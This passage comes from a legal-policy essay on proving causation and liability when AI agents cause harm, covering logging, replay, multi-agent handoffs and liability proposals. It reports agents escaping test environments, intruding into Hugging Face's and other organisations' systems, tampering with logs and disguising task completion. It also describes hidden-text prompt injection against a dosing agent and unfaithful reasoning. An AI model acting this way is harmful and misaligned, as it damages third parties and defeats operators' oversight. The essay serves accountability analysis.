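| Search text | – | The medicine's name and "adult dose" |
| Source | The website's server | The page's full address |
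| Result | No error | The page's full text, including the 50 mg dose and a 2019 revision date, with a fingerprint |
| Model that wrote the search | Its name | Its exact version, with the server software and chips |
| Randomness | – | The key (run 4821, step 2, repeat 0) and the token probabilities |
| Safe to repeat? | – | Yes, because the tool only reads |
| Shared identifier | – | A number that the model supplier and the pharmacy also stored |
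| Kept for | Six months | Ten years |

R4 and R12 do not appear because they concern the whole run and the later analysis.

An expert could learn from the ordinary entry that the agent successfully consulted a website at 14:02. The fuller entry shows that the page listed 50 mg, so the expert could check whether the agent copied the figure correctly. The expert could also replace the saved page with a current one and re-run the later steps.

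### What companies record now

Mahale writes that most monitoring tools already deliver L1. This seems optimistic, at least for tools that use OpenTelemetry's defaults. Because the model's instructions, inputs and outputs are often sensitive and expensive to store, these tools do not record them, and their logs therefore fail R3.

Companies can switch on fuller recording, but it may still leave out the text of retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, which are little help if the page has since changed. A company can avoid this gap by also recording what the tool returned, or by saving the content in separate storage and putting a reference to it in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data.

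The conventions cover little of what L2 requires. Their fields for a model call include the exact model that answered, but not the supplier's chips or server software. They include a seed only if the company sent one with its request, and according to the conventions, reusing that seed only makes the same answer "more likely".

The conventions are still in development, so the defaults could change. Tools built for an older version are supposed to keep using it unless the user switches, so two companies' logs of the same run may use different names for the same thing. Adoption is growing nonetheless. Tom Smith reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) that in October Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers export records of Claude-based agents in OpenTelemetry's format.

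*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes similar gaps in software testing. Raw agent logs have no standard format, and current testing tools offer limited support for logging or replaying the random parts of a run. A long run can also exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to a given failure.

The formal logging standards concentrate on how the software ran. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which calls for error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retries, timestamps and component identifiers. These details would help if the home-care agent's dose check had crashed. But if the check had run normally and wrongly returned "passed", there would be no error to log. The draft prescribes no fixed format and would require long-term retention only where regulatory or legal purposes call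 for it, so logs could be kept for much less than the ten years in R10.

The contents list of the European draft from CEN and CENELEC has no heading on randomness or replay, but it does have one on "continual reassessment of events to log". A company might therefore have to start saving dosing pages after an overdose revealed the danger, which would help later patients but not the one who had already been overdosed.

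By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish a template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after release. Mahale sees this as an opportunity to influence the rules and would put R5, R6, R7 and R9 in those plans. R10 and R11 would probably need a change to the AI Act's logging rules.

### Retired models

R7 identifies the model but does not preserve it. If the supplier retires the model after a year and the patient sues in the third year, the expert may have a complete log but no model to re-run. A newer version is a poor substitute because it may process the same page differently.

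Storing the weights is fairly cheap. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But an exact replay also needs the same server software and chips, which companies regularly replace.

The patient's best protection is probably to test early. If a court ordered several hundred replays while the model was still available, the results would remain available after the model was retired. A French judge might be able to order these replays before any lawsuit, under the power to preserve or establish evidence. Testing the dose check would not require the model.

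### Personal data and trade secrets

The log of the home-care run contains the patient's medical record, and under R10 the company would keep it for ten years. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. Mahale acknowledges this conflict but does not analyse it. The company could argue that it needs the log in case of a claim, and when someone needs data for a legal claim, the GDPR limits the right to have it deleted. That argument is strong for the run that hurt the patient but much weaker for the thousands of orders that went well.

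A law could require the company to keep every full log for the three years in which an injured person can normally sue under the Product Liability Directive, and for longer if someone reports an injury. Germany already requires cars with automated driving to store data for longer after an accident.

Even after the company deletes the content, a fingerprint that matches a web archive's copy of the dosing page would prove that the agent read exactly that text. But someone could work out a short personal detail, such as a dose, from its fingerprint by computing the fingerprint of every plausible dose and seeing which one matches. The software can prevent this by combining the detail with a secret random number before computing the fingerprint.

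Trade secrets are most likely to obstruct R6 and R7. The token probabilities could help a competitor imitate the model, and details of the server setup may be commercially valuable. The specification does not say how to protect this information. The supplier could keep it, publish only its fingerprint, and let a neutral expert run the replay on the supplier's servers. The patient would then have to trust a defendant's computers, but the expert could reduce that risk by first repeating the original run unchanged and comparing the result with the deployer's log.

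### Attribution methods with known error rates

Better records will not help much if nobody knows how reliable the methods for analysing them are. A court needs to know how often a method identifies the wrong step as the cause of failure in runs like the disputed one, and how often it detects a fault in runs that went well.

Current estimates come from benchmarks and simulations, and some are very imprecise. Zheng and colleagues' best score for long runs is 39%, but it apparently comes from only 28 runs, so the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 runs.

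Few researchers who study why agents fail test their explanations by experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on the subject. One coder found one paper in which researchers restored a working state mid-run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. The coders disagreed about other questions too, so these counts are rough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers either to test each explanation by re-running the agent, or to use a method that others have already checked against such tests and report its uncertainty.

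Nobody has yet carried out Mahale's planned experiment on companies' records. It would rank the steps of each run by how long they took, how much text they produced and whether they were the final action, then compare those rankings with each step's measured effect. If the rankings matched the measured effects, ordinary logs would be more useful than they now appear.

Near misses could supply realistic test cases. Whenever a check stops a wrong dose, the company has a real failure that hurt nobody, and it can replay the run while the model is still in service. A few hundred of these cases, with names removed, would test an attribution method better than planted errors would. Companies may hesitate to share them because the records could show that they knew about the danger.

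### Reasoning that reflects what drove the action

An expert could often read the cause of a wrong dose directly from the log if an agent's written reasoning reliably included what determined its choice. In experiments so far, models often leave out a hint that changed their answer, although their written reasoning is more reliable when they need it to do the task. A court cannot tell from these averages how far to trust a particular agent's reasoning on a particular job.

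To measure that, a researcher could have the home-care agent read test pages with planted wrong doses, then use replays to identify the runs in which the page changed the order. The researcher would count how often the reasoning mentioned the page in those runs, and how often it gave the page as the reason for the order in runs where the page made no difference. The second count is needed because an agent that cites its source every time would score perfectly on the first without showing whether the page changed the order. The supplier would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, since further training can change how it reasons. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out the decisive sentence.

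### Interpretability findings that a second analyst can reproduce

The figure of 73.2% for interpretability claims that flip comes from Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). The study tested GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, on the simple task of continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers explain such behaviour by looking for a "circuit", a part of the model's network that seems to produce it.

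An analyst looking for a circuit has to make several choices, such as how to switch off a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published work, and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act, listing which layers of the model contributed most and whether few or many components were involved.

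A preset rule discarded 52.3% of the combinations because they produced no usable circuit. Mahale compared every pair of the remaining 7,561, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The two most common statements contradicted each other. One attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers (41.1% of combinations), and the other to a few components in the late layers (28.5%).

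Some flips were not contradictions, because the two statements named the same layers and differed only on the number of components. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Making every analyst use the same measure of the effect, the most influential single choice, reduced the original figure only to 59.4%. The circuits did contain some information, since the full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs at equal sizes, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits.

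Mahale proposes a rule for regulators that courts could also use. The analyst lists every defensible combination of choices in advance and reports what share of them support the claim. The regulator would accept the claim only if that share reached a set level. The lowest level Mahale considered, 80%, is far above the 41.1% in this study. A judge using this rule would not have to decide which choices were correct. But an analyst could raise the share by leaving inconvenient options off the list, so the opposing expert should help write it. High agreement would not prove the claim, since all the options could have the same flaw.

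The results come from one small model and one task, and Mahale does not know whether larger models would do better or worse. Mahale has not yet run a planned replication on a second small model, though the plan is published.

Even if a statement about early and late layers were perfectly reproducible, a court could not use it to determine why the home-care agent ordered 50 mg. Replay is a better way to show whether the model took the dose from the page or from the patient's record. Interpretability would be more useful where replay cannot help, such as in showing that a supplier could have found a dangerous tendency before release even though its ordinary tests never triggered it.

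## Harm that crosses several companies' systems

The home-care company's log has so far contained most of what the patient needs, because most of the run happened inside one company's system. But agents increasingly pass work to agents that other companies built. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that liability rules still assume one developer, one deployer and one user. An agent can pick the next agent while it is running, so perhaps no one chose the combination of agents that caused the harm.

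### Three versions of the home-care case

Suppose the pharmacy also uses an agent, from a different supplier. The home-care agent orders ten times the right dose, as before, and the pharmacy's agent picks a solution ten times as strong as the one ordered. Assume that either error alone would have caused the same injury. Neither error then passes the but-for test, so each company can say that the patient would have been hurt anyway.

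Courts can still find causation in such cases. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats each of two acts as a factual cause if either alone would have done the same harm at the same time. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not define a causal link, so a European patient depends on national law. Both defects typically cause overdoses, so a court should presume that each caused this one. But if the court insisted on the but-for test, each company could rebut the presumption by showing that the other's error alone would have caused the overdose.

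The rule in *Summers v. Tice* would not help because it deals with doubt about which hunter fired the pellet, whereas here everyone may know exactly what both agents did.

A formula from Hu and colleagues has the same weakness as the but-for test. They measure a company's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the actual run minus its probability in a run without that company's relevant decisions. A company's responsibility is proportional to this number, but is zero if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Institutions such as standards bodies and regulators bear the remaining responsibility if they could have closed the gap. If two companies each make an error that is enough to cause the overdose, removing either company's decisions leaves the probability of harm unchanged, so both contributions are zero. The formula would then assign all responsibility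 for the overdose to institutions, although both companies had made dangerous mistakes.

Suppose the pharmacy made no error, but an outsider had hidden text in the dosing page telling any agent that read it to multiply the dose by ten. The company will blame the outsider. Under Recital 55 of the directive, however, a manufacturer's liability in a product liability claim stays the same when a third party exploits a weakness that makes the product defective. The patient must still show that an agent that obeys hidden text is less safe than the public may expect. That should be possible, because the danger is well known. Hu and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks succeeded up to 47% of the time against GPT-4, a model from 2023.

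The patient has an easier argument about the dose check. A working check would have stopped a tenfold dose whether the page was outdated or malicious, so the patient does not need to find the outsider or explain why the model followed the page's instructions. Evidence about the page could be hard to get, because a website can show planted text only to automated visitors, so a web archive's copy might look harmless.

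In the last version, every component meets its specification. The home-care agent orders 2 ml of a medicine, which is the correct volume of the usual solution. The pharmacy has run out of that solution, so its agent substitutes an approved one that is ten times as strong. It keeps the volume at 2 ml because its specification forbids changing a prescribed amount.

Hu and colleagues argue that a presumption of fault cannot apply to this kind of harm, because no party manufactures the combination. They overstate the problem, at least for product liability. A specification can itself be unsafe, and the directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with the one in question. The pharmacy's supplier should have expected orders by volume, and the home-care company should have expected substitutions. The patient would have a harder time proving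 the claim if neither company could have anticipated the other's rule.

| Tool | Two sufficient errors | Planted instructions | Mismatched specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumptions | Work, unless the court lets each company rebut them with the but-for test | Work against the manufacturer if the agent's weakness or broken check counts as a defect | Fail unless the patient shows that one agent's design was defective, since neither obviously malfunctioned |
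| Burden shifting | *Summers* fails, because there is no doubt about who did what | *Summers* fails because the outsider is not in court, but *Haft* may apply to the missing dose check | Fails unless the patient proves that a company was careless |
| Disclosure | Works once the patient knows that the pharmacy used an agent | Works against the company, but not against an unknown outsider | Works, but the patient needs both companies' logs and specifications |
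| Logging duties | Each log may stop where the other company's system begins | Fail if the log omits the text the agent read | Fail if neither log records the strength and volume together |

The table assumes the logging duties apply to both agents. Disclosure is the most useful tool across the three versions, but it depends on the patient knowing whom to ask.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Its agents escaped a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified itself as the responsible company.

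Several companies held parts of the evidence:

| Company | What it held | What this could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A record of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July | When the agents entered and what they did there |
| OpenAI | The agents' messages, its own security alerts and saved storage | Where the agents came from and what OpenAI had noticed |
| An unnamed storage provider | Files that the agents had left in a customer's account | A link between the two companies' investigations |
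| JFrog, which made the software the agents used to get out | Technical knowledge of its product | Whether OpenAI's account of the weakness was right |

The count of actions comes from Hugging Face's report, as summarised by Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack while investigating activity that had played no part in it. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert drew its attention to agents inside its own network. The investigation that followed led staff to the storage account, where they found Hugging Face login credentials.

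The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. These matches connected the events without anyone having to explain a model's decisions.

Hugging Face could not identify the agents' owner alone, even though it had skilled investigators and a partner willing to compare evidence. Even afterwards, it lacked some of the details. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had named the software the agents used to reach the internet, which Hugging Face's account had described only in general terms.

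OpenAI also held the evidence most relevant to negligence. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to a test in which agents were using a software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A claimant could use these dates to argue that the harm was foreseeable, but could not have learned them from Hugging Face's servers.

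The number of agents would make it harder to single one out. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Separate agents repeated some of the same steps, so removing one might have changed little. A court can avoid this problem because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, but it could not if 700 companies had each run one.

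Painter also testified that agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. An agent's log therefore needs to be protected from tampering by the agent as well as by the company.

People still dispute how complete the public account is. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the June alert and the discovery on 20 July. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI may have limited the audit and that the operation may have been broader than the company had admitted. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" and demanded documents by 1 October, the Deccan Chronicle reported.

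Court cases may force the release of more information. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, so it does not have to prove how much money anyone lost. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the State of California filed its own case on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety.

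### The four cases that Anthropic disclosed

The organisations affected by Anthropic's models had even less information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI's announcement. Without that search, the organisations might never have known they had a claim.

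Anthropic held the transcripts, while its testing partner, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs using an AI agent. That search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a broad scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A company that has kept every log can therefore still give an incomplete answer to a disclosure order, as Tesla did, because it searched in the wrong place.

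Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models read the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and acted recklessly. A defendant could have used the July account to blame a setup mistake, but the September account supports a claim that the models themselves were defective.

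Replay contributed to this change. Anthropic varied the evidence in front of the models:

- For Claude Mythos 5, making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the original result may have been luck.

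These experiments are the closest anyone has come to using replay on a real incident, but the company that could be liable ran them on its own models. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. That scope is broader than METR's review for OpenAI, which examined one week.

Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection is therefore a but-for cause, and a court can establish that from network settings. The affected organisations would not need to establish what the models believed. It is still unclear who was at fault for the open connection. Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which is conducting its own investigation. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the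 fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that is a policy for preventing accidents and not an admission of liability.

### Joint liability and liability placed on one company

Joint and several liability reduces what the claimant has to trace, because each company liable for the same damage owes the claimant the full amount. Recital 53 of the Product Liability Directive applies this rule to the manufacturers of a product and its defective component. If the patient loses €100,000 because a faulty model made the home-care agent defective, the patient can collect the full €100,000 from the agent's manufacturer. That manufacturer can then sue the model supplier for a share, unless it waived this right by contract, which the directive allows if the supplier is a small software company.

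This leaves the companies, which have the logs, to argue about their shares in a second dispute. It also protects the patient if one company is insolvent. But the patient must first prove that the chosen defendant is liable, so joint liability helps the patient little in the case of the mismatched specifications unless at least one design was defective. The rules vary among American states. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

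Legislators can go further and make one company liable whatever the others did. International nuclear treaties make a power plant's operator liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Srinivasan suggests a milder rule for agents, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the agent directing the others is primarily responsible. In the home-care case, the patient would have someone to sue even if the pharmacy's agent had made the only mistake.

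How much the patient must investigate depends on which company the law holds liable. Holding the deployer liable requires the least investigation, because the patient already knows the home-care company's name. However, a small deployer may be unable to pay, and a model supplier would have less reason to make its product safe if the deployer could not recover anything from it. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would hold developers liable for defective designs and failures to warn. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would treat a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Under the bill, the patient would often have to find out who built the agent.

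### Strict liability

A person who blasts rock with dynamite is liable for damage from flying debris, however careful they were. Tech Policy Press published an argument for applying the same rule, called strict liability, to advanced AI, because a serious risk may remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability would help most with the mismatched specifications, because the patient would not have to prove carelessness. It would not help with the two errors that were each sufficient to cause the harm, because the difficulty there is causation.

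The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, combines strict liability with liability placed on one group of companies. Only developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would be liable. A summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines catastrophic harm as any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

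- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

One overdose falls far below these thresholds. Five hundred overdoses in a year might reach them, but somebody would first have to notice that patients of different companies had been hurt through the same model. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it could miss a dangerous model whose developer had found a way to train it with fewer operations.

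In April 2026, OpenAI backed a bill with nearly the opposite effect, Illinois Senate Bill 3444. It would protect frontier developers from liability for harms of a similar size, including 100 deaths or serious injuries. A developer would qualify if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). PPC Land reports that critics call the bill unusually permissive. OpenAI's witness argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework, according to Quartz (2026).

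The bill would make tracing harder because victims would have to prove recklessness as well as causation. In a case like Hugging Face's, the evidence would be internal alerts and staff decisions about them, which only the developer has.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Strict liability is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot manage or insure the risk. American insurers are already withdrawing AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a press report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

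Under these exclusions, proof that the agent caused the overdose may win the home-care patient's lawsuit but also release the company's insurer from paying. The company would then have a reason to argue that a nurse or the pharmacy was responsible. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so both the insurer and the patient would want the agent's log.

A compensation fund can pay without a lawsuit. Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive lets member states use such schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. The US vaccine programme, funded by a tax on vaccines, presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they appeared within a set time of vaccination. Legislators could write a similar list of presumed harms for agents that order medicines, including tenfold overdoses, but could hardly write one for a general-purpose assistant.

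Neither insurance nor a fund removes the need to prove that an AI system was involved. Someone claiming for a vaccine injury must show that they had the vaccine. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by untraced drivers, but they must show that there was a vehicle. The home-care patient would have to show a fund for AI injuries that an agent placed the order, which the patient may not know. Under joint or strict liability, the patient must also identify a company responsible for the system. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it and could have met a fund's requirement, but it could not have sued the right company until OpenAI came forward.

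Only a compensation scheme that pays whatever the cause avoids the question of causation. New Zealand pays for most accidental injuries regardless of fault, but when a patient claims for an injury from medical treatment, it still examines whether the treatment caused the injury.

### Proposals in Congress and from OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted several proposals in Washington. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said of liability, "if you break it, you pay for it". He and the Democrat Chris Murphy want a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Graham wrote on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" the same day.

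Hawley's principle assumes that the victim knows who broke the system. Criminal liability raises a further difficulty because, as Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators, criminal statutes traditionally depend on human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts autonomously. He asked them to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Those harms could include the home-care case.

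Other senators worried about competition. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let agents operate unchecked. They disagreed about regulation in general, and a duty to pay for damage does not by itself require anyone to pause.

Two bills in the House of Representatives might help an injured person more directly. One is the CLAIM Act, proposed by Lori Trahan, which would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The home-care patient has no contract with the model supplier and so is a third party. A separate "kill switch" bill would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to Rep. Lieu's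 office.

A separate draft under negotiation in the Senate would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If it overrode California's AB 316, defendants there could again plead that the AI had acted on its own. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

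OpenAI's requests concern safety rules and reporting more than compensation, even though Altman has suggested a liability framework for autonomous cyberattacks. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks for mandatory national safety requirements but proposes no rule on who pays. One request would still help claimants by requiring a developer to give prompt written notice if its model, during development or testing, bypassed another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data.

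Such a notice would tell the victim that an AI system was involved and whose it was, which Hugging Face could not establish alone. But a developer can report only what it has found, and Anthropic found its January incident seven months later. The duty to notify would also exclude products already in use and accidents without a security breach, so the home-care patient would receive no notice.

### Tracing a run from one company to the next

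Srinivasan would require companies to record, for every handoff between agents, which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity tied to its developer, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it describes.

In the home-care case, the record of one handoff might read "2 ml of the usual solution" and the next "2 ml of the substitute, ten times as strong". Anyone who compared the two records would see the mismatch. To match the records reliably, both companies need the shared run identifier that Mahale's specification calls for. Providing one is technically easy. The Trace Context web standard already passes an identifier from one service to another, although a company can discard it and start a new one when a request arrives from outside.

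Few companies have a reason to cooperate voluntarily. Hu and colleagues point out that testing combinations of components benefits everybody while the company that does it pays for it, so each company's rational choice is to do none. The same reasoning applies to handoff records, which may also supply evidence against the company that keeps them. This is a good argument for making such cooperation a legal duty.

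AB 316 leaves a related gap. It bars the home-care company from arguing in its defense that its own agent acted autonomously. But it does not clearly bar the company from arguing that the pharmacy's agent acted autonomously, if the company did not develop, modify or use that agent. Handoff records would let a court check that claim.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system. They write that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had validly authorised the act. In their design, an independent registry would tie every agent to at least one legal person. Digital rules attached to the agent would determine what it may do, and software would check them when it acts. The open questions they list include testing the design and specifying which attacks it must withstand.

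The registry would work like a car's number plate, which an injured pedestrian can use to find out whom to contact but not whether the brakes failed. Even that would help the patient, who would learn that the pharmacy used an agent and who answers for it. The registry should list the company that answers for the agent in use, and not only the agent's developer, because the home-care company, the developer and the model supplier may all be different.

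Neither proposal would have reliably identified the Hugging Face attackers. Those agents used other people's login credentials, which would have led investigators to the wrong people. Handoff logging would also miss the planted instructions, because the duty to record applies only to agents and the instructions came from a web page. The home-care company would still have to save the text its agent read.

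Identifiers are therefore most useful between companies that intend to do business with each other, such as a home-care company and a pharmacy. Even without legislation, a deployer in that position can refuse to connect its agent to another system unless the system's operator agrees to store the shared identifier, keep its records for at least three years and name a company responsible for them.
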